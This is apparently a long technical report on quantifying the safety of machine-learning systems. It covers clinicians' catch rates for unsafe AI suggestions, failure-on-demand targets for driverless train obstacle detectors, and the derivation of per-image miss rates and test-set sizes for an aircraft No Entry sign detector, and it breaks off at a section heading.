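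The grading may work because the physicians had already rated specific actions. Absolute scores from language models can be nearly useless without a shared definition of each score. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different models' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04, or almost no agreement. It also cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. A patient who reads an unsafe answer at home may have no doctor to catch the error.

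Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each worked on six cases. The physicians wrote better plans with AI assistance than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the AI's. Better advice would not have closed that gap, because the AI had already suggested the missing actions.

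### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of this bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Recent experiments with medical staff also gave very different results, so a team can't assume a standard figure for the bias.

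*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the study most relevant to the invented ward. In this simulation, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and an actor playing a nurse. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves and made two of the six unsafe. Doctors chose a dose before and after seeing each suggestion, then said whether they would stop the suggested dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

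The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion, although asking for help does not by itself correct the error. They also stopped 29% of the safe suggestions. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. Two junior doctors who had planned to stop an unsafe suggestion changed their minds when the nurse argued for it.

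Doctors who were offered faulty AI recommendations scored lower than those offered accurate ones in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, even though all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and for half of the doctors, three of the six contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the 73.3% average may include doctors who never saw the errors.

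*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment that found a much larger effect. The 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, to build their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but not enough for a hospital to rely on senior radiologists to catch wrong suggestions.

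Doctors can also improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions on which the AI often did badly. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think the advice may have prompted the physicians to reconsider. More than four in ten choices were still not the best available, though these were not necessarily dangerous.

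A team has to check what each percentage measures before using it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports automation bias of only about 7% among 28 pathology experts. But that figure covers only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, so it leaves out experts who were wrong both before and after the advice. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of all incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them. For a safety calculation, the team needs to measure, with its own staff and display, the share of dangerous suggestions that staff stop before a patient is harmed.

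### Time, information and independence

Industrial safety engineers have long had to decide how much risk reduction to credit to a person who responds to an alarm. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one function. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives example classes of safety alarm. The lower class covers functions that fail on at least one demand in ten, so they reduce the risk tenfold at most. An 83% catch rate would reduce it about sixfold. A hospital that wants to claim more than that needs evidence that the person has enough time and information and judges independently of the advice.

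A person may need more time than a designer expects. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR), says that safety systems in nuclear plants should not depend on operator action within about the first 30 minutes. A hospital can't adopt that figure, since doctors often have to act within minutes, but it can compare the time available with the time a proper check takes. Doctors in the mock ward had about seven minutes per patient and were under no time pressure. A doctor with 20 suggestions to review in an hour has at most three minutes for each. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time limits didn't make automation bias more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger.

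The person also needs a way to tell that the advice is wrong, and an explanation on the screen may not provide one. Doctors in the mock ward looked at unsafe suggestions more than at safe ones, but they didn't pay more attention to the explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor more often. A warning from another source may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

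Independence is the easiest of these to lose. Slides from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) list cases where HSE would not count an operator as an independent layer of protection, such as when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. Similarly, a doctor on a ward is not an independent check if they compare a suggested dose with the same faulty blood pressure reading that the model used. The doctor will find that the dose fits the reading, even though both are wrong.

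The advice can also influence the doctor. Rosbach and colleagues asked their experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. To limit this influence, doctors can record their own decision before they see the advice, as they did in the mock ward, and ask a colleague when the two differ widely. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. But recording a decision first takes time, so a busy ward may have to reserve this procedure for the most dangerous drugs.

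### How the catch rate changes the number of dangerous failures

Suppose the invented ward receives 10,000 suggestions a year and 1% of them are unsafe. If every unsafe suggestion that staff miss leads to a dangerous failure, then:

dangerous failures = suggestions × unsafe share × (1 − share caught)

| Share of unsafe suggestions that staff catch | Dangerous failures a year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 |
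| 95% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 83% | 17 |
| 50% | 50 |

A team that assumed 99% when the true figure was 83% would have 17 times as many dangerous failures as it expected with the same model. The measured figure has a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 91%, which gives between 9 and 25 dangerous failures a year.

The true catch rate on a ward may be even lower. A third of the suggestions in the mock ward were unsafe, and in the diagnosis trial, the doctors given flawed advice received errors in half of their recommendations. On the invented ward, a doctor would see 99 good suggestions for every bad one and have much less reason to be suspicious.

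The calculation also leaves out good advice that staff reject. If they rejected 29% of the 9,900 safe suggestions, as the doctors in the mock ward did, that would be about 2,870 a year. Most of those patients would probably still get a reasonable dose. But if 1 in 100 went without treatment they needed, that would add about 29 dangerous failures, more than the 17 from wrong advice.

False alarms can lower the catch rate. Suppose the ward adds a warning that marks doubtful suggestions. Staff catch an unsafe suggestion only if the warning marks it and they check it properly. At its first setting, the warning marks 90 of the 100 unsafe suggestions and 198 (2%) of the safe ones, so nearly a third of the 288 warnings are genuine. If staff properly check 95% of the genuine warnings, they catch about 86 unsafe suggestions and miss 14.

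Suppose the warning is then made more sensitive. It now marks 95 of the unsafe suggestions, but also 1,980 (20%) of the safe ones, so only about 1 warning in 22 is genuine. If staff grow tired of the false alarms and properly check only 60% of the genuine warnings, they catch 57 unsafe suggestions and miss 43, three times as many dangerous failures as before.

The drop from 95% to 60% is assumed, not measured, but the team can calculate how large a drop would cancel the new setting's benefit. The new setting is safer only if staff still properly check more than 90% of the genuine warnings, because 90% of 95 is about 86, the number they caught before. The ward could test this by inserting known unsafe suggestions into a simulated shift with a realistic number of false alarms.

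## Choosing what the failure rate is counted against

A team can count dangerous failures against demands or against hours of operation. On the invented ward, staff missed 17 of 100 unsafe suggestions in a year, which led to 17 dangerous failures. A ward that received ten times as many unsafe suggestions would have 170 if its staff caught the same share. The rate per demand would be the same, but the rate per hour would be ten times as high.

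### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers call the share of demands on which a safety function fails its probability of failure on demand. Multiplying it by how often demands occur gives the hourly rate:

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a people detector fails on 1% of demands. On a remote railway line with one demand every 10,000 hours, it fails dangerously once every million hours. In a warehouse with one demand every hour, it fails dangerously once every 100 hours.

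IEC 61508 sets failure limits per demand and per hour for its four safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how dependable a safety function has to be. The per-demand limit applies if demands come no more than once a year, and the hourly limit applies if they come more often.

| Level | Failures per demand must be below | Dangerous failures per hour must be below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
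| SIL 2 | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁸ |

In every row, the hourly limit is the limit per demand divided by 10,000. Since 10,000 hours is a little over a year, the two columns agree for a function that people need about once a year, but not for one they need much more often. The warehouse detector, which is needed once an hour and fails on 1% of those demands, is well below the SIL 1 limit of 10% per demand, but its hourly failure rate is 1,000 times the SIL 1 hourly limit.

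The multiplication can also mislead for hardware. The saw's relay had a mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years. If the factory tests it only once a year and nobody lifts the guard in between, a weld stays hidden for about six months on average, so the relay is out of action about 1% of the time. Multiplying that 1% by 2,500 guard lifts a year gives 25 dangerous failures a year. The true figure is about one every 50 years, because the first lift after a weld reveals it and somebody replaces the relay. Nobody replaces a detector after a miss, so it can also miss the next person in its path. For the detector, 2,500 demands with a 1% chance of failure each would produce about 25 dangerous failures.

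Counting failures against hours has a different weakness, because hours in which nobody needs the safety function provide almost no evidence of whether it works. On the remote line, a detector with a dead camera that always reports a clear track would have a 37% chance of going 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure, because that is the chance that no demand occurs in that time.

False alarms are easier to count against hours, because they happen when there is no demand. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If it raises a false alarm on one image in a million and each alarm stops the train, the train will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours.

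### The 1% target in safe.trAIn

The German research project safe.trAIn studied obstacle detection for driverless regional trains, which run on open lines where people, trees and cars can get onto the track. In the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) says the system must detect people on the track and heavy obstacles that could injure passengers in a collision.

The project measured safety by the probability of failure on demand because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. It set the target at 1%. Zeller gives the source as "ATO-Risk project and further analysis". ATO-Risk, a study for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, looked for acceptable levels of risk in automated train operation.

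The talk doesn't include the calculation that led to 1%. This matters because 1% can correspond to very different hourly rates, depending on how often demands occur. The target meets the hourly limit for SIL 3 if a train has at most one demand in 100,000 hours, but only the limit for SIL 1 if there is one demand in 1,000 hours. A railway that adopts the target should therefore also record how often it expects demands, and check that figure once trains are running.

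The choice of measure has led to controversy in some places, according to a talk by Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility listed in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025). The abstract doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that railway engineers usually work with a tolerable hazard rate, which is hourly.

Published accounts also differ on how the project justified the target. European rules, quoted in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025), allow a railway to show that a risk is acceptable by applying codes of practice, by comparison with similar systems, or by an explicit estimate of the risk. Zeller presents the target as a comparison, under the heading "overall as good as driver". Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list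 it under explicit risk estimation. New evidence about how well drivers detect obstacles could change a target based on comparison with drivers, while the number of obstacles and the harm they cause matter more for a target based on a risk estimate.

### When failure on demand equals 1 minus recall

Recall, a common machine-learning score, is the share of things a detector should have found that it did find (true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives). Zeller treats the probability of failure on demand as 1 minus recall, so a 1% target becomes a recall of 99%. This is convenient because machine-learning engineers already measure recall from labelled recordings, but the equivalence holds only if the team counts in a particular way.

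Each encounter has to count once, however many images it spans. Suppose a team films 100 people for 100 images each. One detector misses everyone in the first 20 images, while they are still far away, then finds them all in the remaining 80, early enough to avoid danger. Its recall per image is 80%, but it has no dangerous failures. Another detector finds 98 people in every image and never finds the other two, so it fails on 2% of demands despite a recall per image of 98%.

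A true positive also has to mean that the safety function succeeded. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.9 m/s² needs about 430 m to stop, even if its brakes act immediately. If the detector first reports a person 200 m ahead, an ordinary test would count a correct detection, but the train would still hit them at about 73 km/h. Zeller's instruction to judge true positives and false negatives against the definition of the safety functions covers this case, and it means the team can't calculate recall until it has written that definition. For a person who steps onto the track 200 m ahead, the definition has to state whether prompt braking is enough, as it did for the picker who stepped out 2 m in front of the truck.

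The test scenarios need to occur in the same proportions as real demands, or the team has to weight the results to correct for the difference. For example, a detector might miss 0.2% of people by day and 5% at night. If nine out of ten test scenarios take place by day, it fails on 0.68% of them and meets the 1% target. If half of the people who actually walk onto the line do so at night, it fails on 2.6% of real demands. A railway may not know the true proportions, since few people report that they have trespassed, so it is safer to apply the 1% target separately to each condition that matters.

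Simulation can supply night scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film, but the detector may behave differently on simulated images. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that safe.trAIn could not show that it had sufficiently addressed the gap between synthetic and real data, or that the detector was reliable in unusual cases. Both shortcomings would affect how far a recall of 99% on the project's scenarios applies to a real line.

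Even when counted correctly, recall measures only detection. If the rest of the braking function fails on a further 0.1% of demands, a detector that just meets a 1% failure target gives a total failure rate of about 1.1%. The team has to decide whether the target applies to the detector or to the whole function.

### Other targets for trains

Rail researchers have published targets that are hard to reconcile. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They consider it strict enough because a freight train carries fewer people than a passenger train. They also cite ATO-Risk, which treated SIL 3 as the strictest level needed and allowed lower levels in some circumstances. Another project cites ATO-Risk for a target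 of 1% per demand.

Thomas and Conrad add two figures for human drivers. The first is a simple assumption that a driver makes 10⁻³ errors an hour, or one every 1,000 hours, which they consider a comparatively demanding standard for a perception system. But the second comes from a recent study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, because they had little chance of detecting the obstacle and reacting in time.

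When the rates are converted to a common basis, they depend heavily on the assumed number of demands. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two a day, although their figure includes occasions when fog or a covered lens degrades the images, as well as obstacles. The other column is based on one demand in 10,000 hours.

| Published figure | With one demand in 10,000 hours | With two demands a day |
|---|---|---|
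| 1% per demand (safe.trAIn) | One dangerous failure in 1,000,000 hours | One dangerous failure in 1,200 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (Gleirscher and colleagues) | May fail on 0.1% of demands | May fail on 0.00012% of demands |
| 10⁻³ per hour (assumed driver error) | May fail on every demand | May fail on 1.2% of demands |

The figure for driver error is close to safe.trAIn's target at two demands a day, but it sets no limit on a quiet line. The 1% target is ten times looser than the freight limit on the quiet line and more than 8,000 times looser on the busy one.

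The 30% figure doesn't fit in the table because it counts encounters in which nobody could have stopped the train in time. On that basis, drivers fail on 70% of demands, and a system that failed on 1% would be 70 times better. If demands included only encounters in which stopping was possible, drivers would fail less often, and the same system might be only slightly better or even worse. A claim that a train is as good as a driver therefore has to count the same encounters for both.

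Gleirscher and colleagues meet their limit with redundant detectors. A module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are independent, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. At two demands a day, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) This is far above the limit, so they combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. This reduces the rate to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, about 1/300 of the limit.

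That result assumes that the three modules fail independently. Suppose that in one of every 100 cases where a module misses an obstacle, the other two miss it as well, perhaps because it is the same colour as the ballast. The combined system would then have at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, 13 times the limit. The paper proposes a statistical test for whether two channels rely on the same parts of an image, but channels that use different pixels could still miss the same obstacle. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be a more direct check.

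### How much testing supports a 1% claim

If a system really fails on 1% of demands, its chance of getting through one demand is 0.99, and its chance of getting through *n* independent demands is 0.99ⁿ. At 299 demands, this falls just below 5%. A team that tests 299 independent demands without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1%. Stricter claims need more tests, roughly three divided by the target:

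| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Independent demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A system can meet the requirement and still be likely to fail the test. One that fails on 0.5% of demands, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a failure. If the team allows one failure, it needs 473 demands. The team has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts, because if it adds more tests after each failure until the total looks acceptable, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

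An hourly claim takes much longer to support from ordinary operation. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and note that such totals are hard to reach in practice. One train would have to run continuously for more than 340 years to accumulate 3 million hours. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a trial in the Netherlands in which a driverless train, with a safety driver aboard, completed 49 runs in the summer of 2025, totalling 9 hours 45 minutes, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. The trial let engineers study how the train behaved, but it was far too short to measure a rate of rare failures.

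Counting against demands has a practical advantage because a team can stage them. If one demand occurs naturally every 10,000 hours, 299 would take about 3 million hours. A test crew with dummies and a closed stretch of track could stage the same number in a few weeks. But staged demands are only as realistic as the crew can make them, and the result doesn't show how often real demands occur.

As with the stopped car, images of one person aren't independent, because their clothes, posture and lighting hardly change from one image to the next. Counting each image as a separate test therefore overstates the evidence. If a team films 30 people for ten seconds each at ten images a second, it has 3,000 images but only 30 demands. If the detector makes no errors, the 30 demands support a claimed failure rate of only about 10%, while 3,000 independent tests would support 0.1%.

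Whole encounters can also depend on one another. A crew that places the same dummy in the same orange coat at 299 points along the track has tested one person many times. The coat, posture, weather, background and time of day need to vary roughly as they do on the line. A crew with only 50 nights for testing can stage six encounters a night to reach 300 demands, but fewer than 300 of them will be independent if fog affects every encounter on the same night.

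The result also applies to only one version of the model. Retraining may fix one kind of miss and introduce another, so an engineer can't simply add last year's successful demands to this year's. Similarly, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that relying on a record of past use requires the software and the chip to stay exactly the same, which keeps developers from improving a model quickly. A team that retrains every month could run 299 staged demands on each version, but could not accumulate 3 million hours on any one of them.

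### Whether a trained model can have a failure probability

Some safety engineers object to all of these calculations because, once training has ended, a model normally gives the same output every time it processes the same image. It seems odd to give a probability for something that is bound to happen.

The objection rests on the distinction in functional safety between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure, such as a welded contact, happens at an unpredictable time because of wear, and engineers estimate its rate. IEC 61508 describes a systematic failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", such as a mistake in the specification. For systematic failures, standards usually prescribe how engineers should specify, review and test, rather than requiring a rate. Software errors are systematic, and a detector's inability to recognise kneeling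 people seems to be too.

Engineers have argued about this for years on a system safety mailing list. In 2019, Bruce Hunter wrote that it was too early to dismiss machine-learning failures as just software or systematic failures. He accepted that they have deterministic causes in the learning process, the environment and the data, but thought it also mattered whether a system keeps learning after release. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, questioned whether the causes were deterministic. A neural network performs trillions of calculations, and he doubted anybody could determine the effect of the rounding errors. Rounding can change an output close to a decision boundary, but it is unlikely to explain why a detector keeps missing kneeling people.

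When aviation committees were drafting guidance on machine learning, Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told the list that committee members disagreed about whether a model has failure modes and failure rates, just as engineers had long disagreed about conventional software. EASA, the European aviation regulator, had accepted both concepts for machine-learning models, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has neither. The question matters in aviation because engineers often derive a model's requirements from an hourly limit for the aircraft.

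Braband and Schäbe favor a probabilistic approach. They argue that most machine learning is a form of statistics, similar to fitting a line to data, so some wrong answers are expected. They would treat these as random dangerous failures and give them part of the failure budget normally reserved for hardware. In their example, a program classifies objects as "left" or "right" from a single measurement. SIL 1 allows failure on 10% of demands, and they allot 5% to the hardware and 5% to the algorithm. Half of the algorithm's share covers wrong classifications, and the other half covers the risk that the training sample gave a misleading estimate of the average measurement or its spread.

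They call the example academic because it assumes the measurements follow a known bell curve. Nobody has an equivalent formula for images of people on railway lines. For real systems, they suggest using a simpler conventional system to check the AI's decisions and block dangerous ones, unless the AI has no safety role.

Braband and Schäbe attribute the failures to random behaviour of the software itself. This assumption is unnecessary, because the randomness can come from the inputs. Suppose a turnstile jams whenever somebody carries an umbrella through it. The mechanism is deterministic, but the station can still measure the share of passengers it stops, which might be 2% in a dry month and 40% in a wet one. Similarly, a frozen detector misses a person in a fixed set of scenes, and its probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next demand will be one of those scenes.

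On this account, a miss can have a systematic cause even though whether it occurs is a matter of chance. The safe.trAIn engineers seem to have worked on that basis. Zeller and Schnitzer describe AI as introducing new sources of systematic failures, yet the project set a probability as its target. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise estimate a probability for what they call systematic classification errors.

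Morikawa and Matsubara proposed borrowing a method from IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. A sensor's readings vary with its surroundings, and they argue that a model's outputs do too. Their requirement is:

P > 1 − L ÷ D

Here *P* is the probability that the output stays within a safe range, *L* is the hourly limit on dangerous failures, and *D* is the number of demands per hour. This restates the relation from the start of the section, since it requires *D* × (1 − *P*) to be less than *L*. For SIL 3, the specification requires *P* to be greater than 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that implies four demands an hour.

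To show this directly, a team would need about 120 million independent demands without a failure. Morikawa and Matsubara avoid this in their example by assuming that a model's errors in measuring distance follow a bell curve, so that engineers can calculate how often large errors occur from the common small ones. But an error as rare as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ is more than five standard deviations from the average, and few test sets would show whether the curve still holds there. The curve also leaves out any person the model misses completely, because that person has no measured distance. Morikawa and Matsubara acknowledge that the specification isn't widely used and that each industry should discuss whether it suits machine learning.

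The sceptics are right that a model's errors differ from the failures of worn relays. A second relay helps because both are unlikely to weld shut on the same day, but a second copy of the same detector would miss the same kneeling person if it received the same image. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only for random hardware faults and doesn't cover failures caused by imperfect machine learning. A team that multiplies the miss rates of two detectors therefore needs evidence that they miss different people.

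The probability also changes with the mix of demands, even if the model stays the same. If a new footpath brings more people across the line at night, a detector that met the target last year may no longer meet it. The team should therefore state the operating conditions and mix of demands under which a failure probability was measured, and measure it again when either changes.

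## Deriving requirements for the model from the failure target

A limit on dangerous failures applies to the whole system, but a machine-learning engineer needs a number for the model. The two can differ a great deal, because post-processing makes up for some of the model's errors and failures in other parts of the system also count toward the limit. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the derivation for an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs, and believes the paper is the first to do so systematically. The derivation starts from a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 and ends with a miss rate per image and a number of test images. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it assumes that misses in successive images are independent. If they aren't, the system can fail hundreds of times more often than the limit allows.

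### A system that detects No Entry signs

Airports put No Entry signs where aircraft must not go, such as at the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. An aircraft that passes one may meet another coming the other way, or may roll onto a road that crosses its path. Pilots watch for the signs themselves, and the system is an additional protection that warns them if they are distracted. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, assessed the original version. It can also apply the brakes automatically, but Pai considers only the alert, which the system produces in four steps:

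1. A forward-facing camera films the scene, and pre-processing turns the video into images like those used in training.
2. A neural network looks for a No Entry sign in each image.
3. Post-processing takes 12 successive results and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections, in any order.
4. The braking controller receives the confirmation and sends an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew.

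Pai treats the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing as one AI component, whereas the 2024 study placed the confirmation step in the braking controller. Under Pai's newer boundary, the component outputs a confirmed sign, so missing the sign in one image is not a component failure.

The number of images comes from the 2024 study. Pai doesn't repeat the derivation, but the number fits the figures in the paper well. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 30 knots covers 15.4 m a second. It travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at the maximum 6 m/s². The system has to detect signs from up to 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm one. At ten images a second, the system gets 12 images in that time.

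These distances depend on hard braking. At 3 m/s², the aircraft needs 86 m to react and stop, so it would pass the sign even if the system alerted the crew at 85 m. In the form used for the warehouse truck, a definition based on these figures might read:

> When an aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots approaches a No Entry sign in its path, the system fails dangerously if it does not alert the crew at least 66 m before the sign, whatever the cause.

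### Failure conditions and the fault tree

In aviation, the derivation starts from failure conditions, which are effects on the whole aircraft. The two that matter here are loss of the alert without the crew knowing and malfunction of the alert. Dmitriev and colleagues rated both as minor because pilots remain the main protection. US guidance allows a minor failure condition to occur once in 1,000 flight hours on average, or 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the system had to stop the aircraft without a pilot's help, the severity would probably be higher and the limit stricter.

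Engineers divide this limit among the possible causes with a fault tree, a diagram that has the unwanted event at the top and its causes underneath. When any one cause can produce the event, they join the causes with an OR gate and, if all are rare, add their probabilities. When several causes must occur together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

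The top event in Pai's tree, a malfunction of the alert, can result from a fault in the flight warning system's display, a malfunction of the braking controller, other hardware failures or a wrong result from the AI component. The system is a single chain, so any one of these is enough to cause it. If there were two independent detectors and either could raise the alert, an AND gate would join their failures. Each detector could then miss 1 sign in 71 and the pair would still meet the limit of 2 in 10,000.

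Aviation fault trees normally leave out errors in conventional software, because developers address those through a rigorous process. Pai follows this practice for the controller's software but includes the AI component's insufficient performance as an event with a probability. This relies on the view that a fixed model has a failure probability because the scenes it receives vary.

The new tree also corrects the old one. The 2024 study limited "malfunction" to an alert that sounds when there is no sign. It treated a missing alert, when no alert sounds despite a sign, as equivalent to a lost alert. But an alert is lost when the system is unavailable, for instance because the controller has no power, while an alert can be missing even when every part of the system is running normally. Pai therefore puts missing alerts under malfunction.

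The correction leaves the numerical limit unchanged, but it affects which protections engineers can rely on. A self-test can find a controller without power, and a warning light can show the crew that the alert is unavailable. Neither would help if the network didn't recognise a sign, because the controller would receive the same result as it would for an empty taxiway. A team that classified missing alerts as lost ones might assume its self-test catches failures that it can't detect.

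The allowance for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a tenth of the limit for the whole failure condition, which is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight if an average flight lasts four hours. The 2024 study assumed two No Entry signs per flight and halved the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, but it makes more sense as a limit per sign. An aircraft that approaches two signs, with a 2 × 10⁻⁴ chance of missing each, has about a 4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of missing at least one, which matches the allowance per flight.

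### From 2 in 10,000 to a miss rate per image

The component fails to confirm a sign if the network detects it in five or fewer of the 12 images, which means missing it in seven or more. Pai assumes that the network has the same probability *p* of missing the sign in every image, and that a miss in one image doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin:

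probability of exactly *i* misses = C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, any particular pattern of seven misses and five detections has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 in 100 million, and there are C(12, 7) = 792 such patterns.

| Misses in 12 images | Possible patterns | Probability at *p* = 0.1 |
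|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 | 220 | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | Less than 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1,586 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The component would miss about 1 sign in 20,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. It would reach the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the per-image miss rate *p* rose to about 0.1239, which Pai gives as 0.124. The paper sets the requirement for *p* at 0.1, which leaves a margin. Under this calculation, a network with 90% recall per image is good enough for a system that may miss 1 sign in 5,000.

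Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images. This is the average number of misses (1.2) plus one standard deviation (1.04), divided by 12. It allows two misses but not three, although the component can still confirm a sign after six misses. A network that exactly met its 0.1 requirement would exceed the ratio on about 11% of approaches. The ratio could be useful as a warning sign during monitoring, but using it as a pass mark for each approach would reject many safe ones.

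### Where the 26,393 test images come from

Nobody can measure the network's true miss rate, because that would require testing it on every image of a No Entry sign it might ever receive. Machine-learning engineers call the true error rate the generalization error. Pai shows that for a yes-or-no detector, the generalization error equals the probability of failure per image, since both are the combined probability of all the images the network gets wrong.

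Engineers can only estimate this rate from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is far from the truth:

chance that the measured and true rates differ by more than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2*n*ε²)

Here *n* is the number of independent test images and ε is the largest difference the team will tolerate. If δ is the chance the team will accept of exceeding that tolerance, the number of images has to be at least:

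*n* ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and δ at 0.001. The logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6009, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,392.02, which rounds up to 26,393 images.

If the network misses 10% of these images, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sample rate is off by more than the tolerance. At 11.2%, the binomial formula gives about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per approach, roughly half the limit.

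The number of images required depends heavily on the tolerance. Using the full distance of 0.024 would reduce it to 6,599, while halving the tolerance to 0.006 would raise it to 105,569. The choice of δ is also debatable. Pai relates δ to the size of the failure limit, but δ is the chance of a misleading test and the failure limit is the chance of missing a sign, so they don't need to be similar. At the original tolerance, a δ of 5% would require 12,809 images.

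Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any bounded data. Pai notes that a normal approximation can reduce the required sample size. With a miss rate near 0.1 and the same tolerance and δ, it requires about 6,800 images.

Pai suggests that the same procedure could set the size of the training set. That would be a mistake with this simple formula, which applies to a model that engineers fixed before they looked at the data. Training fits the network to the training images, so its miss rate on them will usually be lower than on new images. The formula is suitable for a test set kept separate from training.

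The images also have to be independent and represent the airports where the system will work, so 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches would not be enough.

### When the misses come together

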